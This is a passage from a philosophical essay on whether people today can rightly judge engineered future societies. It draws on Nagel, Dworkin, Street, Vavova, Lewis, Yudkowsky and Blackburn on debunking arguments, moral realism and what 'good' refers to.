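2. Every evaluator's values have causes that did not select them for being correct.
3. If having such causes disqualified an evaluator, nobody could judge any future, and that includes the objector and the future's inhabitants.
4. So having such causes does not, by itself, disqualify present evaluators.

To disqualify an evaluator is to give her verdict no weight at all. A court disqualifies a juror who has taken a bribe, but not one who would have had different opinions if she had grown up in another town. The argument concerns the kind of history that everybody has, so a particular cause, such as a bribe, could still disqualify a particular person. The argument is also compatible with the view that everybody should trust her own values a little less because of where they came from, but may still judge.

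The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that at least one evaluator can judge. A thorough sceptic could accept all three premises and conclude that nobody is fit to rank futures. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help people who raise the symmetry objection on the descendants' behalf, because if nobody can judge, the inhabitants' approval of their own society counts for nothing either.

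### Judging from no particular standpoint

A critic who distrusts her own upbringing cannot avoid using her own values by averaging many people's. Suppose she ranks the Merged by polling a thousand judges with different histories. She has to choose the judges. If she wants one for every possible set of values, then for each judge who prefers the Merged to us, another has the reverse preference, and the poll ends in a tie. If she leaves out sadists and people who rank societies by how much purple they contain, she is using her own values to exclude them. Deferring to the inhabitants doesn't avoid the problem either, for the reason Glover gave.

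Thomas Nagel offers a more promising method in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He thinks objectivity comes in degrees. A person becomes more objective by stepping back from her first view of something and forming a new conception that also describes that view and her own place in the world. Physicists did this when they moved from how objects look and feel to the properties that explain those appearances. Nagel thinks people can do something similar with values. A person treats the way things matter to her as an appearance, and asks which of her apparent reasons still seem to be reasons when she considers herself as one person among many.

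Nagel imagines a patient in a burn ward who hears the man in the next bed say he hopes they will both get morphine. The patient understands why the man wants some for himself, but can't see what reason he has to want anyone else to get it. Nagel expects readers to find the patient's attitude very strange. People in severe pain don't ordinarily think it matters only because it is theirs. When they take a more detached view, they still see a reason for anyone to want the pain to stop.

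Nagel's method can remove some bias. Ruth used a small version of it when she compared her childhood with that of her friend from the crowded house. But people who step back still have to decide which reasons survive, and they decide by what still seems to them to be a reason. If they step back so far that they are only describing the world, they will find no values in their description, but this won't show that there are none, because they have stopped asking about them. Nagel's method therefore doesn't refute the premise that every evaluation uses some evaluator's values. Bernard Williams, who criticised the related idea of an ideal observer, doubted that people should even want to step back very far.

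Nagel's work helps to correct a mistaken inference from the premise. Every temperature reading comes from some thermometer, but a room's temperature doesn't depend on which thermometer is in it. Similarly, every evaluation comes from some evaluator, but it could still be true or false regardless of what she thinks. Someone can therefore accept the premise whether or not she is a *realist* about value, someone who believes that some things are good or bad, or right or wrong, whatever anyone's attitude to them.

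In *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It* (1996), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the stronger claim that people can assess moral judgments only by making other moral judgments, because nobody can stand outside morality and inspect it. Suppose one person says that abortion is wrong, another says that it isn't, and a third says that neither opinion can be true because there are no moral facts. Dworkin argued that the third person has taken a side without realizing it, because if there are no moral facts, abortion is not wrong.

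Philosophers who deny that there are moral facts usually reject this reply. When they say that abortion is not wrong, they mean only that nothing is wrong, not that morality permits it. But the standpoint reply needs much less than Dworkin claimed. Someone who raises the symmetry objection says that neither evaluator *may* privilege her own values. That is a claim about how people ought to treat one another's outlooks, not a description of the origins of values from outside, and the objector had to rely on some of her own values to reach it.

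Dworkin also argued that a moral belief's origin can't count against it, because no moral conclusion follows from a causal fact alone. If a person finds that her upbringing led her to the view that her reasons support, she can simply "count it as a piece of luck". If he is right, Ruth could easily dismiss the symmetry objection. Much of the later work on evolution and upbringing has been about whether he is right.

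### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Even if our moral judgments evolved because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, it doesn't follow that they evolved regardless of their truth. People sometimes make this inference when they defend the premise about causes too quickly. Humans presumably evolved the ability to do simple arithmetic because it helped them to reproduce, but it helped because it was accurate. An ancestor who saw three bears go into a cave and two come out was safer if she could subtract.

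Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, tries to show that values are different. Part of her evidence that natural selection influenced them is that some judgments are much more common than others. People in very different cultures think they have a reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a favour. Almost nobody thinks they should harm people who have been kind to them, or that a child's death is something to aim for. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping others that have groomed them or shared food with them.

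Street thinks that natural selection acted on older and simpler tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, rather than on whole moral opinions, and that these tendencies influenced people's judgments once they could reflect and talk. If we had evolved as lions did, men might often feel called on to kill children who were not their own, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If we had evolved as social insects did, people might care about their own survival only so far as it was useful to the community, and they might well admire the Contented Servants. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and says that her argument depends on their being roughly right.

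The dilemma is for realists, who have to say how these evolutionary influences relate to the truths about value they believe in. If a realist says there is no relation, she must accept that natural selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. A realist who denies any relation should therefore conclude that most of her judgments about value are probably false.

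An obvious reply is that people have spent thousands of years correcting their inherited impulses by reflection. Street accepts that reflection has had a very large influence on what people value. But she says that people can test some of their values only by holding others fixed, as in reflective equilibrium. If natural selection distorted all their values, it also distorted the ones they use for testing. Street compares this to cleaning contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

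This is a problem for anyone who hopes Ruth's method will eventually lead her to truths that are independent of her, but not for Neurath's sailors. They only had to keep the ship afloat and improve it by standards they had on board, and were not trying to reach a harbour.

The realist can say instead that there is a relation, because natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Derek Parfit suggested that humans might have been selected for responding to reasons as cheetahs were selected for speed. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks that, as a scientific hypothesis, it loses to what she calls the adaptive link account. On that account, judging that I should help those who help me was useful because it prompted my ancestors to respond in ways that helped them reproduce, much as a reflex pulls the hand away from a hot surface. The judgment was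 useful whether or not it was true. This explanation does not need independent truths about value, and it makes much clearer why people hold these particular judgments. It also shows how a moral judgment differs from the subtraction about the bears, because explaining why correct subtraction kept people safe requires mentioning how many bears were in the cave.

Street says a similar dilemma arises for any cause of our values, not only evolution, provided its influence is extensive enough and the best explanation of that influence leaves out the truths the realist believes in. Upbringing and culture probably meet both conditions for many values. A maker's design would meet them easily. The best explanation of why a Contented Servant values service is that her makers wanted servants, and whether service is good plays no part in that explanation.

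The Wider Circle is a partial exception to the premise about causes. Its makers gave their descendants concern for animals because they believed that animals matter, so they selected these values for being correct, as far as they could tell. But they could only judge this by their own values, and the same question arises about where those came from. The premise is true of the Wider Circle only if we trace the causes back one generation, to the makers' own values.

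### What Street's way out means for the descendants

Street escapes the dilemma by rejecting realism. On her view, natural selection and other causes gave each of us a starting stock of evaluative attitudes, and what is valuable depends on those attitudes. In the version she uses as her example, a judgment that a person has a reason to do something is true if that person would make it in reflective equilibrium. On this account, it is no coincidence that breaking a bone is bad and that evolutionary theory would predict we think so. It is bad because we evolved to mind it and would still mind it after considering everything else we care about.

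People can still be wrong on this view. If a man thinks that someone's belonging to another group is a reason to treat her worse, and he would not think so after full reflection, he is mistaken now. But if all his values would survive full reflection, their history can't make them mistaken. The premise about causes is still true, since natural selection did not favor values for being right. It is no longer worrying, though, because on this view there was no independent set of right values that natural selection could have failed to produce.

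In later work she called the position Humean constructivism, after David Hume. *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012) is about what we should conclude from the fact that our values could have been different. She accepts that valuing things does not by itself lead every possible evaluator to the same values. If the emperor Caligula valued torture above everything else, reasoned perfectly and had no other value that conflicted with it, he would have reason to torture people. Human beings share many reasons because they happen to share much of their nature and circumstances.

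A defender of the standpoint reply could adopt this position, but it gives her little to say against engineered descendants. If the Merged judge's values hold up when each is examined in light of the others, then on this view she is right about what she has reason to do, just as Ruth is right about her own reasons. Ruth may object to creating the Merged, but she can't also say that they are making a mistake. On this view the Contented Servants aren't mistaken either, if their makers left no conflicts in their values.

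The seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common realist response to the dilemma. If the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also seems to refute realism about reasons for belief, since natural selection influenced how we weigh evidence too. But most people find it much harder to accept that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes. Street says in a note that she thinks the dilemma can be extended to reasons for belief.

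Whichever side is right about realism, this response supports the premise that disqualification would spread to everybody. The objector who tells Ruth to disregard her values because of their causes relies on a standard of good reasoning, namely that a belief's causes should have some connection to its truth. That standard also has a causal history. If a history of this kind were disqualifying, the objector would have to give up the standard she used to disqualify Ruth.

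### When learning a cause should lower confidence

The cause of a belief may still matter. The philosopher Richard Joyce describes a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, and another that makes them believe he won it. Suppose someone who has always believed that Napoleon lost learns that somebody once slipped her the first pill. Her belief is true, but Joyce says she should treat it as dubious until she finds some evidence for it. He thinks evolutionary explanations cast the same doubt on our moral beliefs, since natural selection would have given us those beliefs whether or not they were true.

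The pill example is convincing about Waterloo because anyone who learns about the pill can check her belief against books by people who never took it. She also already knew that battles leave records and that taking a pill is no way to learn about them. Someone who doubts all her moral beliefs at once has no similar independent source. To conclude that natural selection is a bad guide to morality, she already needs some idea of what morality is like, for example that having many surviving children isn't the same as being good.

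Joyce claims that nobody has a believable account of how moral facts could help to explain our moral judgments. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, disagrees. He argues that whether there is such an account depends on what we may assume about moral truth, and that some reasonable assumptions would allow at least a partial one. A debunker can reply that those assumptions are unreasonable, but if she can show that without mentioning evolution, she no longer needs the argument from evolution.

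Upbringing provides more realistic examples. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He came to accept the distinction between analytic sentences, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic sentences, whose truth also depends on how the world is. Later he noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard, where Quine taught, mostly rejected it. Both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think that the distinction is sound, and he never worked out what to do about it.

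White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins by noting that some causes of belief are harmless. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Cohen's case is different because his choice of university influenced his belief without being a reason for it.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls such a cause an irrelevant influence, and asks when learning that one has affected a belief should make a person less confident in it. She rejects Dworkin's answer, that it never should. If I learn that somebody hypnotised me into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, I should trust the belief less, even if I remember what seemed to be good evidence for it. Dworkin accepted that even discoveries like this should not lower my confidence, which is hard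 to believe.

Street replied to Dworkin in *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It*, which Hull's *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism* describes as a continuation of her sceptical attack. She compares a realist who trusts to luck to someone who buys a lottery ticket and concludes, without hearing the result, that she has won. This is a good objection to trusting a single doubtful belief when we have other beliefs to check it by, but a weaker one to trusting all our values together. We know the odds in a lottery because we know how many tickets there are and how the draw works. To know the odds that our values are correct, we would need some idea of which values could have been correct, formed without using any of our own.

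Vavova uses an invented experiment to show the difference between having evidence that one's judgment was distorted and knowing only that it could have been. A volunteer watches a video, reads some data about whether pets help chronically ill old people, finds the data convincing and buys a puppy for her grandmother. She then gets an email from the experimenters saying that half of the videos contained hidden cues that made people read the data as favouring pets, and that they can't tell her which kind she saw. She now has evidence of a 50 per cent chance that something distorted her judgment. She can't dismiss this by reasoning that pets do help the chronically ill, that she believes they do, and that she must therefore have been lucky enough to see a clean video. The experimenter has no need to worry, because she knows only that somebody might in principle have primed her too.

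Vavova concludes from cases like this that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. Vavova contrasts this with a stricter principle, on which a person must revise a belief unless she has good independent reason to think she is *not* mistaken. White is suspicious of such demands because they lead to general scepticism. Nobody could satisfy the stricter principle for all her beliefs at once, because she would have no independent evidence left.

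Many presentations of the symmetry objection depend on the stricter principle. The objector asks Ruth to show, without using her values, that natural selection and her childhood gave her good ones. Ruth can't, and the objector concludes that she isn't entitled to judge. On Vavova's principle, her inability to show this is not evidence that she is wrong. She has to revise her views only when she has a particular reason to think her history misled her, and she can still use most of her beliefs to look for one.

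Someone who looks into where her beliefs came from may find reason to doubt them. Setting aside his views about analytic sentences, Cohen thought Harvard would have trained him as well as Oxford did. If there is a fact of the matter about those sentences, either the Oxford students or the Harvard students are wrong, and nothing independent of the dispute suggests it is the Harvard students. So Vavova thinks he should become less confident. She adds that the case would be different if he had learned that Harvard's professors were unusually charismatic and Oxford's were dull, since Harvard students would then be more likely to have followed their teachers without good reason.

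Ruth can apply the same test to her views about the Merged. She sets aside her beliefs about privacy and asks whether growing up among the Merged would have made her a worse judge of it. She and a judge raised among the Merged each lack an experience the other has had, so neither is better placed on that count. If Ruth finds no other reason to trust one of them over the other, she is in Cohen's position and should be less sure that the Merged lack something important. But she should not become certain that the Merged are right, because she is no worse placed to judge than they are.

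She should worry more about the Wider Circle. Someone who eats meat and wears leather has an interest in believing that animals matter little. She knows from other disputes, such as those about slavery, that people who profit from a practice tend to find reasons for it. This is evidence of error, and she can recognize it without first deciding how much animals matter. Her confidence should fall because of a common bias with a known direction, which is a much more specific reason for doubt than the fact that evolution made her.

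At first sight, the Contented Servants have the strongest reason of all to doubt their values. A servant who learns that her makers gave her a love of service because they wanted servants is much like the volunteer who reads the email. Her makers would have done the same whether or not a life of service was good for her. If she has other values, perhaps an interest in her friends or in music, she can use them to ask whether her love of service deserves her trust.

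But her makers might have left her nothing else to use. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose beliefs form an upside-down pyramid, with his belief in analytic sentences at the bottom supporting all the others. To assess that belief independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes, and then he couldn't assess anything. Her principle therefore does not require him to revise it. The same would hold for a servant whose every other value rests on her wish to serve. This is uncomfortable, because servants whose makers shape them thoroughly enough will never have to doubt what they were given. Vavova restricts her principle to ordinary, local errors and says nothing in favour of such a belief. Still, the servant's lack of a reason to revise is not a sign that she is right.

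Ruth's reasons to revise may be weaker if evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends this view, known as permissivism, and argues that some worries about the influence of schools and communities go away if it is true. If Ruth and the Merged judge have both responded reasonably to everything they know, then learning that she would have disagreed under another upbringing doesn't show Ruth that she has been unreasonable. Vavova answers that she might still learn that she has violated her own standards, for instance by reading a friend's life less charitably than her own. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that learning where a belief came from can by itself reduce its justification, as when a theist learns that her faith is due to her religious upbringing. That would support discounting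 inherited values in general, for everyone with an upbringing, but not disqualifying a judge.

### Unavoidable is not the same as justified

Even if we have no choice but to judge by our own values, as defenders of the standpoint reply often say, it doesn't follow that those values are any good. A sailor who steers by compass must use a broken one if it is the only one she has, but that doesn't make it accurate.

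David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) makes a related objection to philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, who try to derive norms from what it is to act. Roughly, they hold that every agent has a certain aim simply because she is an agent, and that this aim gives her standards she can't reject. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who behaves much like an agent but lacks the aim. If someone tells her that she isn't a real agent, she can ask why she should want to be one.

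Enoch rejects the usual answer that the question is idle because nobody can opt out of agency. Suppose someone is playing a game of chess that she can't leave. Under the rules, checkmate wins, but she can still ask whether she has any reason to try to win, and she might play half-heartedly. Being unable to stop playing doesn't give her a reason to care about the result.

Ruth can't stop evaluating, in roughly the way the player can't stop playing. If she argued that her values must be sound because she can't judge without them, Enoch's objection would defeat her argument. By the same reasoning, the values of Kelly and McGrath's random killer would be sound, since he can't judge without his either.

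The four-step argument avoids this objection because it concludes only that accidental causes don't disqualify anyone. It uses unavoidability to show that a certain test is bad because every possible judge would fail it, not as evidence for any value. A driving examiner who discovered that no one could pass her test would have learned something about the test, but not that all the candidates drive well.

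Enoch himself thinks that being unable to do without something can sometimes justify relying on it. In a 2008 paper with Joshua Schechter, he argued that we may rely on our most basic ways of forming beliefs when we could not otherwise succeed at a project that reason requires us to pursue, such as making sense of the world or deliberating about what to do. Being stuck in a project, as in the chess game, isn't enough to justify this reliance, because the project must be one we ought to pursue.

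People whose decisions will influence what later generations are like seem to have a project of this kind. If they refuse to think about which future would be better, they will still influence it by neglect. They can't deliberate without any values, so they have some justification for using their own. This justifies judging by one's own values, but it doesn't show that any particular value is correct.

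### The descendants can use the same argument

The Merged judge can make the same four-step argument. She evaluates our society by her values. Those values have causes that did not select them for being correct. If such origins disqualified her, they would also disqualify Ruth. So they don't, by themselves, disqualify her.

Ruth might object that somebody designed the Merged judge's values, while her own just happened. It is not obvious why this should count in her favour. Natural selection did not favour values for being good, whereas makers can care whether the values they design are good, and the Wider Circle's makers did. Ruth's parents, her teachers and many advertisers also tried to influence what she would care about, so her values did not simply happen. A designer's motive and methods can matter a great deal, as they do for the Contented Servants, because they are evidence about whether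 a particular influence distorted a particular value. Ruth has to ask the same question about her own history.

The standpoint reply can't show that present judges have more authority than engineered ones. A juror can't defend her vote against another juror's by pointing out that she is on the jury, because the other juror is on it too.

The symmetry objector is right that accidents lie behind the values on both sides, allowing for makers who tried to get things right. But she is wrong to infer that neither evaluator may use her own values to judge the other's, because that inference depends on a test that would disqualify her as well. She can still say that neither evaluator can defend her verdict by pointing out that the values behind it are hers, or that she had to start from them, since the other can say the same. She can also say that if Ruth finds no independent reason to think herself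 better placed than the Merged judge, Ruth should be less confident about the point they disagree on.

The objector concluded that the critic's condemnation carries no more weight than the inhabitants' approval. Given what the objector has shown, it could carry more weight, less or the same, depending on the case. A critic of the Contented Servants can point out that their makers had a motive to make them approve, and that they would have approved even if service were bad for them. She has no similar objection to the Merged's approval unless she learns something about why their makers wanted shared memories. When she condemns the Wider Circle for caring too much about animals, they can reply that she eats meat and so has a motive to discount animals' interests.

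However, only Ruth's generation has the power to decide, since it can prevent the Merged from ever existing. But Ruth has this power because she was born earlier, which is another accident and no evidence that she judges better.

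## What "good" refers to when values change

Ruth says it would be bad to create the Contented Servants. Three centuries later, one of the Servants says that a life of service is good. They seem to contradict each other, but whether they do depends on what each means by "good". If the word refers to whatever the people living at a given time value, then the Servant is right about her own time and Ruth was wrong about it, because the makers produced people who value service. The standpoint reply lets Ruth judge by her own values, but this would be of little use to her if anyone able to design people could make her judgment false in this way. So a defender of the reply also has to explain whose values determine what "good" refers to.

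Realists have less trouble with this question than people who think value depends on attitudes, as Street's constructivism holds. Realists think Ruth and the Servant are both talking about something that depends on neither of them.

### Lewis's dispositional theory

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston discussed theories that analyse value in terms of what people would favour under suitable conditions. Smith explained the appeal of these theories. When someone judges that an act is right, she seems to express a belief, but she also seems to have some motive to do it, unless something like depression interferes. Motives consist partly of desires, and it is puzzling that a belief should bring a desire with it, since believing something is different from wanting something. The connection is much less surprising if believing that an act is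 right means believing that we would want it under suitable conditions.

Lewis was concerned with value in general, rather than with rightness as Smith was. In *Dispositional theories of value*, reprinted in 1999, Lewis starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. He refines this to what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, then asks what valuing is, what kinds of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily.

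David Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who wishes he could stop wanting cigarettes desires them without valuing them. On Lewis's account, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Those are conditions of full imaginative acquaintance, in which we imagine the thing as vividly and completely as possible, including what it would be like to live with it.

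On Lewis's theory, people can be wrong about value. Ruth wanted solitude and was glad to want it, but she had never properly imagined a life without it. If she would stop being glad once she had imagined both lives, and so would other people, then solitude was never a value, even if she thought it was. Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of attitudes, but he denies that our beliefs about value are automatically true.

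The definition also makes it harder for a careless designer to instil values. A grown Delta in *Brave New World* who vividly imagined enjoying a garden might wish he could enjoy one, and then he would not value his conditioned hatred of flowers. To instil that value, Huxley's state would have to make him want to go on hating flowers even after he had imagined the alternative. The makers of the Contented Servants did something of this kind, and Lewis's definition does not rule it out.

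### Who "we" are

The "we" in Lewis's definition is ambiguous in the same way as "the mayor" in "In 2060 the mayor will speak Spanish." That sentence may mean that whoever is mayor in 2060 will speak Spanish, or that the current mayor will have learned it by then.

On the *flexible reading*, "we" means whoever is speaking or living in the situation under discussion. Something is good at a time, or in a possible history, if and only if the people living then or there would be disposed, under full imaginative acquaintance with it, to desire to desire it.

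On the *rigid reading*, "we" means us as we actually are. Something is good, at any time and in any possible history, if and only if we, with the dispositions we actually have now, would be disposed, under full imaginative acquaintance, to desire to desire it.

What "polite" refers to depends on people's attitudes at the time. If people in 2200 greet each other by touching elbows and think it rude not to, then touching elbows will be polite in 2200, and somebody who had engineered them to like it would really have changed what is polite. Few people would object to that. But if "good" works in the same way, the owner of a dangerous mine can make the miners' lives good either by making the mine safer or by breeding miners who like danger and want to go on liking it.

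On the rigid reading, only the safer mine would count as good. The owner can change what his miners value, but "good" still refers to what we would value, and we would not want to start to like being crushed. Similarly, we can say that servitude would still be bad if everybody came to love it.

Lewis doubted that rigidifying, which means tying the word "good" to our actual dispositions, removes the worry about contingency. On his theory it isn't quite true that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admits that this "comes too close for comfort". Speakers who rigidify today can deny that cruelty would have been good if people had grown up admiring it. But those people could have tied their own word "good" to their own dispositions and said, just as truly in their language, that kindness would be bad even if everyone came to like it. Rigidifying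 changes how we describe these people, but it doesn't make our dispositions less accidental or give us a reason to prefer them.

A relativist avoids choosing between the readings by saying that things are good only by the standards of one group or another, just as a car moves at one speed relative to the road and another relative to the lorry beside it.

The table applies the three readings to the test futures. It assumes that the makers were thorough, so the inhabitants would still want to have their desires after imagining every alternative. It also assumes that "we" would share Ruth's considered view of the Merged and the Servants.

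| | Flexible reading | Rigid reading | Relativist reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Merged | Good | Openness good, inability to keep a memory private bad | Good by their standards, mixed by ours |
| The Contented Servants | Good | Bad, however much they approve | Good by their standards, bad by ours |
| The Wider Circle | Good | Good if we would want their concern for animals after fully imagining what animals undergo | Good by their standards, and by ours on the same condition |

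Every entry in the flexible column is "good", and the same would be true for any other society with thorough makers. Someone deciding which people to create can therefore learn from this reading only that she should avoid makers who leave the job unfinished.

The rigid reading is less conservative than it sounds. Many people who eat meat have never tried to imagine an animal's life in any detail. If they would want to care more after doing so, then the Wider Circle's concern is already good by today's standard, and the Wider Circle would be right to condemn us. If they would not, the rigid reading implies that the Wider Circle care more about animals than is good. This might seem wrong to someone who thinks that moral progress could go further than anything imagination would lead us to want.

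### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a position close to the rigid reading in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He distinguishes two ways of using a word like "sexy". It can mean "attractive to a given admirer", and then we need to know both the admirer and the person admired to apply it. Or it can name one particular taste, and then we need to know only about the person admired. Yudkowsky thinks "right" works in the second way. It names a particular standard, made up of questions such as whether a child survived, whether anyone else died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and many others that nobody could list in full.

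He imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. Killing would still be wrong, because "right" never meant "whatever my brain currently approves of". He might then kill people, but something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

Yudkowsky uses arithmetic to explain how a standard found only in human brains can still make judgments true. Suppose a creature's brain automatically labelled every group of objects with its remainder after division by five, but the creature knew nothing about division. Seventeen stones would look "two-ish" to it. The creature would be wrong to think that two-ishness is an extra physical property like electric charge, but right that the stones have it. Yudkowsky thinks rightness is like this, except that the calculation is enormous and nobody can write it down.

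For Yudkowsky, the standard also includes the arguments that would persuade a person if he heard them. His present values therefore only approximate what is right, and he can be wrong about slavery or animals, as earlier people were. Lewis allows for error in a similar way, but relies on imagination instead of arguments.

Yudkowsky denies that this gives humans any special licence, though it may seem to make human values correct by definition. He argues partly that "humans want it" is not one of the considerations that make something right. He contrasts using an intuition with mentioning it. Someone who says that interracial marriage disgusts him, and that his disgust is a moral intuition, is mentioning the intuition and expects other people to defer to it. But there is no general rule that people should obey their intuitions, let alone do whatever evolution programmed them to do. A person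 who replies that the marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent is using her intuitions to make an ordinary moral argument. By the same reasoning, Ruth can object to the Merged's inability to keep a memory private by explaining what they lose. Saying that humans tend to dislike this would not strengthen her objection.

Yudkowsky also imagines the Pebblesorters, a species that cares only about arranging pebbles in heaps whose sizes are prime numbers. He thinks humans are better than the Pebblesorters because humans care about sentient lives, and that the Pebblesorters are "p-better" than humans, where "p-better" is the corresponding word for their own standard. Humans and Pebblesorters could agree on both statements, so on this view they want different things but don't disagree about what is right. He prefers the human standard because it is concerned with what is right, and he doesn't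 count its being human as a further reason.

Yudkowsky accepts that a Pebblesorter could give a parallel speech, and that no moral argument would move every possible mind. He hopes that humans with ordinary brains would agree about much more than they do now if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think, because they share so much of their psychology. But redesigning human psychology may remove the basis for this hope. The Merged probably still have most of what Yudkowsky lists, and an argument about fairness might well persuade them. It is less clear what argument about independence could persuade a Servant.

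Yudkowsky's view also depends on being able to tell when his outlook has changed without changing the standard, as with a pill, and when a good argument has taught him what the standard required all along. Most real influences on a person's values are harder to classify. If Ruth lived among the Merged for ten years and came back admiring them, the experience might have taught her something, or it might only have worn down her liking for privacy. Lewis has a similar difficulty, since vividly imagining a life for long enough may change the person who imagines it.

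### Could our deepest values be wrong?

The philosopher Simon Blackburn defends a view that faces a similar problem about error. As an expressivist, he thinks that someone who calls servitude wrong is expressing an attitude, not describing a fact as she does when she says that grass is green. With his *quasi-realism*, he tries to show that expressivists can still talk as realists do, for example by saying that servitude would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. On his account, a speaker who says this is condemning servitude in that imagined situation from the attitudes she has now, which has much the same result as the rigid reading.

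In his review *Quasi‐realism and Relativism*, the philosopher A. W. Moore doubts that quasi-realists can say an ethic reflects people's desires and attitudes while denying that it could vary as they do. Without that possibility, he argues, the claim that it reflects them sounds hollow. A quasi-realist can answer that people's moral outlooks do vary, although she condemns some of them. That seems a fair answer, but her condemnation is then one more attitude, which people whose outlooks she condemns need not share.

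Quasi-realists also have to explain what people mean when they say "I believe this, but I might be mistaken." Blackburn's answer is that people admire qualities such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and know they may not have enough of them. To worry about being mistaken is to worry that improving in these respects would change one's mind. He says it would be "unpardonably smug" to think oneself exempt.

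Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), argues that this explanation works for many ordinary errors but fails for a fundamental one. Michael Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. On Blackburn's account, to worry that my belief is mistaken is to worry that some improvement would lead me to abandon it.
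2. A belief is *stable* if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it.
3. So if one of my moral beliefs is stable, I can't coherently worry that it is mistaken.
4. Other people's stable beliefs can still be mistaken, because I don't have to accept the outlook from which they decide what counts as an improvement.
5. I therefore have a guarantee against fundamental error that I deny to everyone else.

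For example, a Contented Servant's belief that service is good is stable because her makers made sure she would reject any change that threatened it. Ruth can easily say that this belief is both stable and mistaken. But suppose Ruth's belief that servitude is bad is also stable. If she can't wonder whether it is mistaken, she treats her own belief very differently from the Servant's, although each of them would defend her belief against every proposed improvement.

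Ridge notes that "stable" is ambiguous when several changes follow one another. Ruth might ask whether she would abandon the belief through any series of changes that she approves of now, that she would approve of on looking back from the end, or in which she approved of each change as it came. The answers can differ, since small steps that each seemed sensible could take Ruth to an outlook she now rejects. Ridge thinks Egan's argument needs stability at every stage, because only then does the believer have no rational way to give up her belief.

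Blackburn replied to Egan in *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009). Ridge reports him as arguing that Egan confuses a change that *is* an improvement with one the believer *would regard* as an improvement. A stable belief survives every change the believer would regard as an improvement, but it might not survive a real improvement that she would fail to recognise, so it can be stable and mistaken. Ruth can apply this to herself as well as to the Servant, and say that there may be a better outlook than hers that she would never see as better.

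Ridge accepts Blackburn's point but thinks it is incomplete. Expressivists aim to explain moral talk by saying what state of mind it expresses, and Blackburn hasn't said exactly what state of mind Ruth is in when she thinks that one of her beliefs is stable but might still be wrong. Ridge tries to answer this from the meaning of "might". Roughly, to say that something might be so is to say that acceptable standards of evidence permit believing it, given what we know. Ruth can then think both that her belief would in fact survive every improvement and that her evidence doesn't rule out its being false. In *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), James Lenman instead tries to soften Egan's charge by considering what the vice of smugness is and what role the corresponding virtue plays.

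Blackburn's reply works better for him than for Lewis or Yudkowsky. As an expressivist, he doesn't define "improvement", so he can say that he might fail to recognise a real one. Lewis defines value by what we would desire to desire after imagining everything fully, so on his theory we can't do that and still be wrong about what is valuable. Yudkowsky tells people that nothing guarantees they are infallible, and he is right about the values they have now. But he can't allow for an error that no argument would ever lead him to recognise.

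### What each reading costs

A defender of the standpoint reply should reject the flexible reading. She wants to judge possible futures, but on this reading a sufficiently skilled designer can make any of them good. The reading also gives every society the immunity that Egan objected to. Once the Servants have imagined the alternatives and still want to want service, they can't be wrong about whether service is good in their time. No society has a privilege over the others, but only because no society's deepest values can be mistaken.

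The relativist reading better reflects the symmetry between Ruth and the Servant. But it removes their disagreement, since "bad by Ruth's standards" and "good by the Servants' standards" can both be true. It also helps Ruth little in deciding whether the Servants should exist. She has to vote by some standard, and the relativist reading doesn't specify which. If she uses her own, she will vote as she would on the rigid reading.

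The rigid reading comes closest to what people seem to mean when they condemn *Brave New World*, and it best suits the standpoint reply. Anyone who defends this reading has to accept that we could not be wrong about value after imagining everything fully. This concession is smaller in practice than it sounds, because nobody has imagined everything fully, and Ruth has already changed her mind about solitude after thinking about one friend. It still matters, most of all for the Wider Circle, whose values might be better than anything we could come to want.

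She must also say who "we" are. If "we" are everyone now alive, there may be very little that we would all desire to desire, and so very little that is good. Smith notes that someone can accept a dispositional theory and still think that no moral judgment is true. If "we" are only Ruth and people like her, more things will be good, but Ruth and a neighbour with different dispositions will mean different things by "good", so the rigid reading would have the same problem as relativism.

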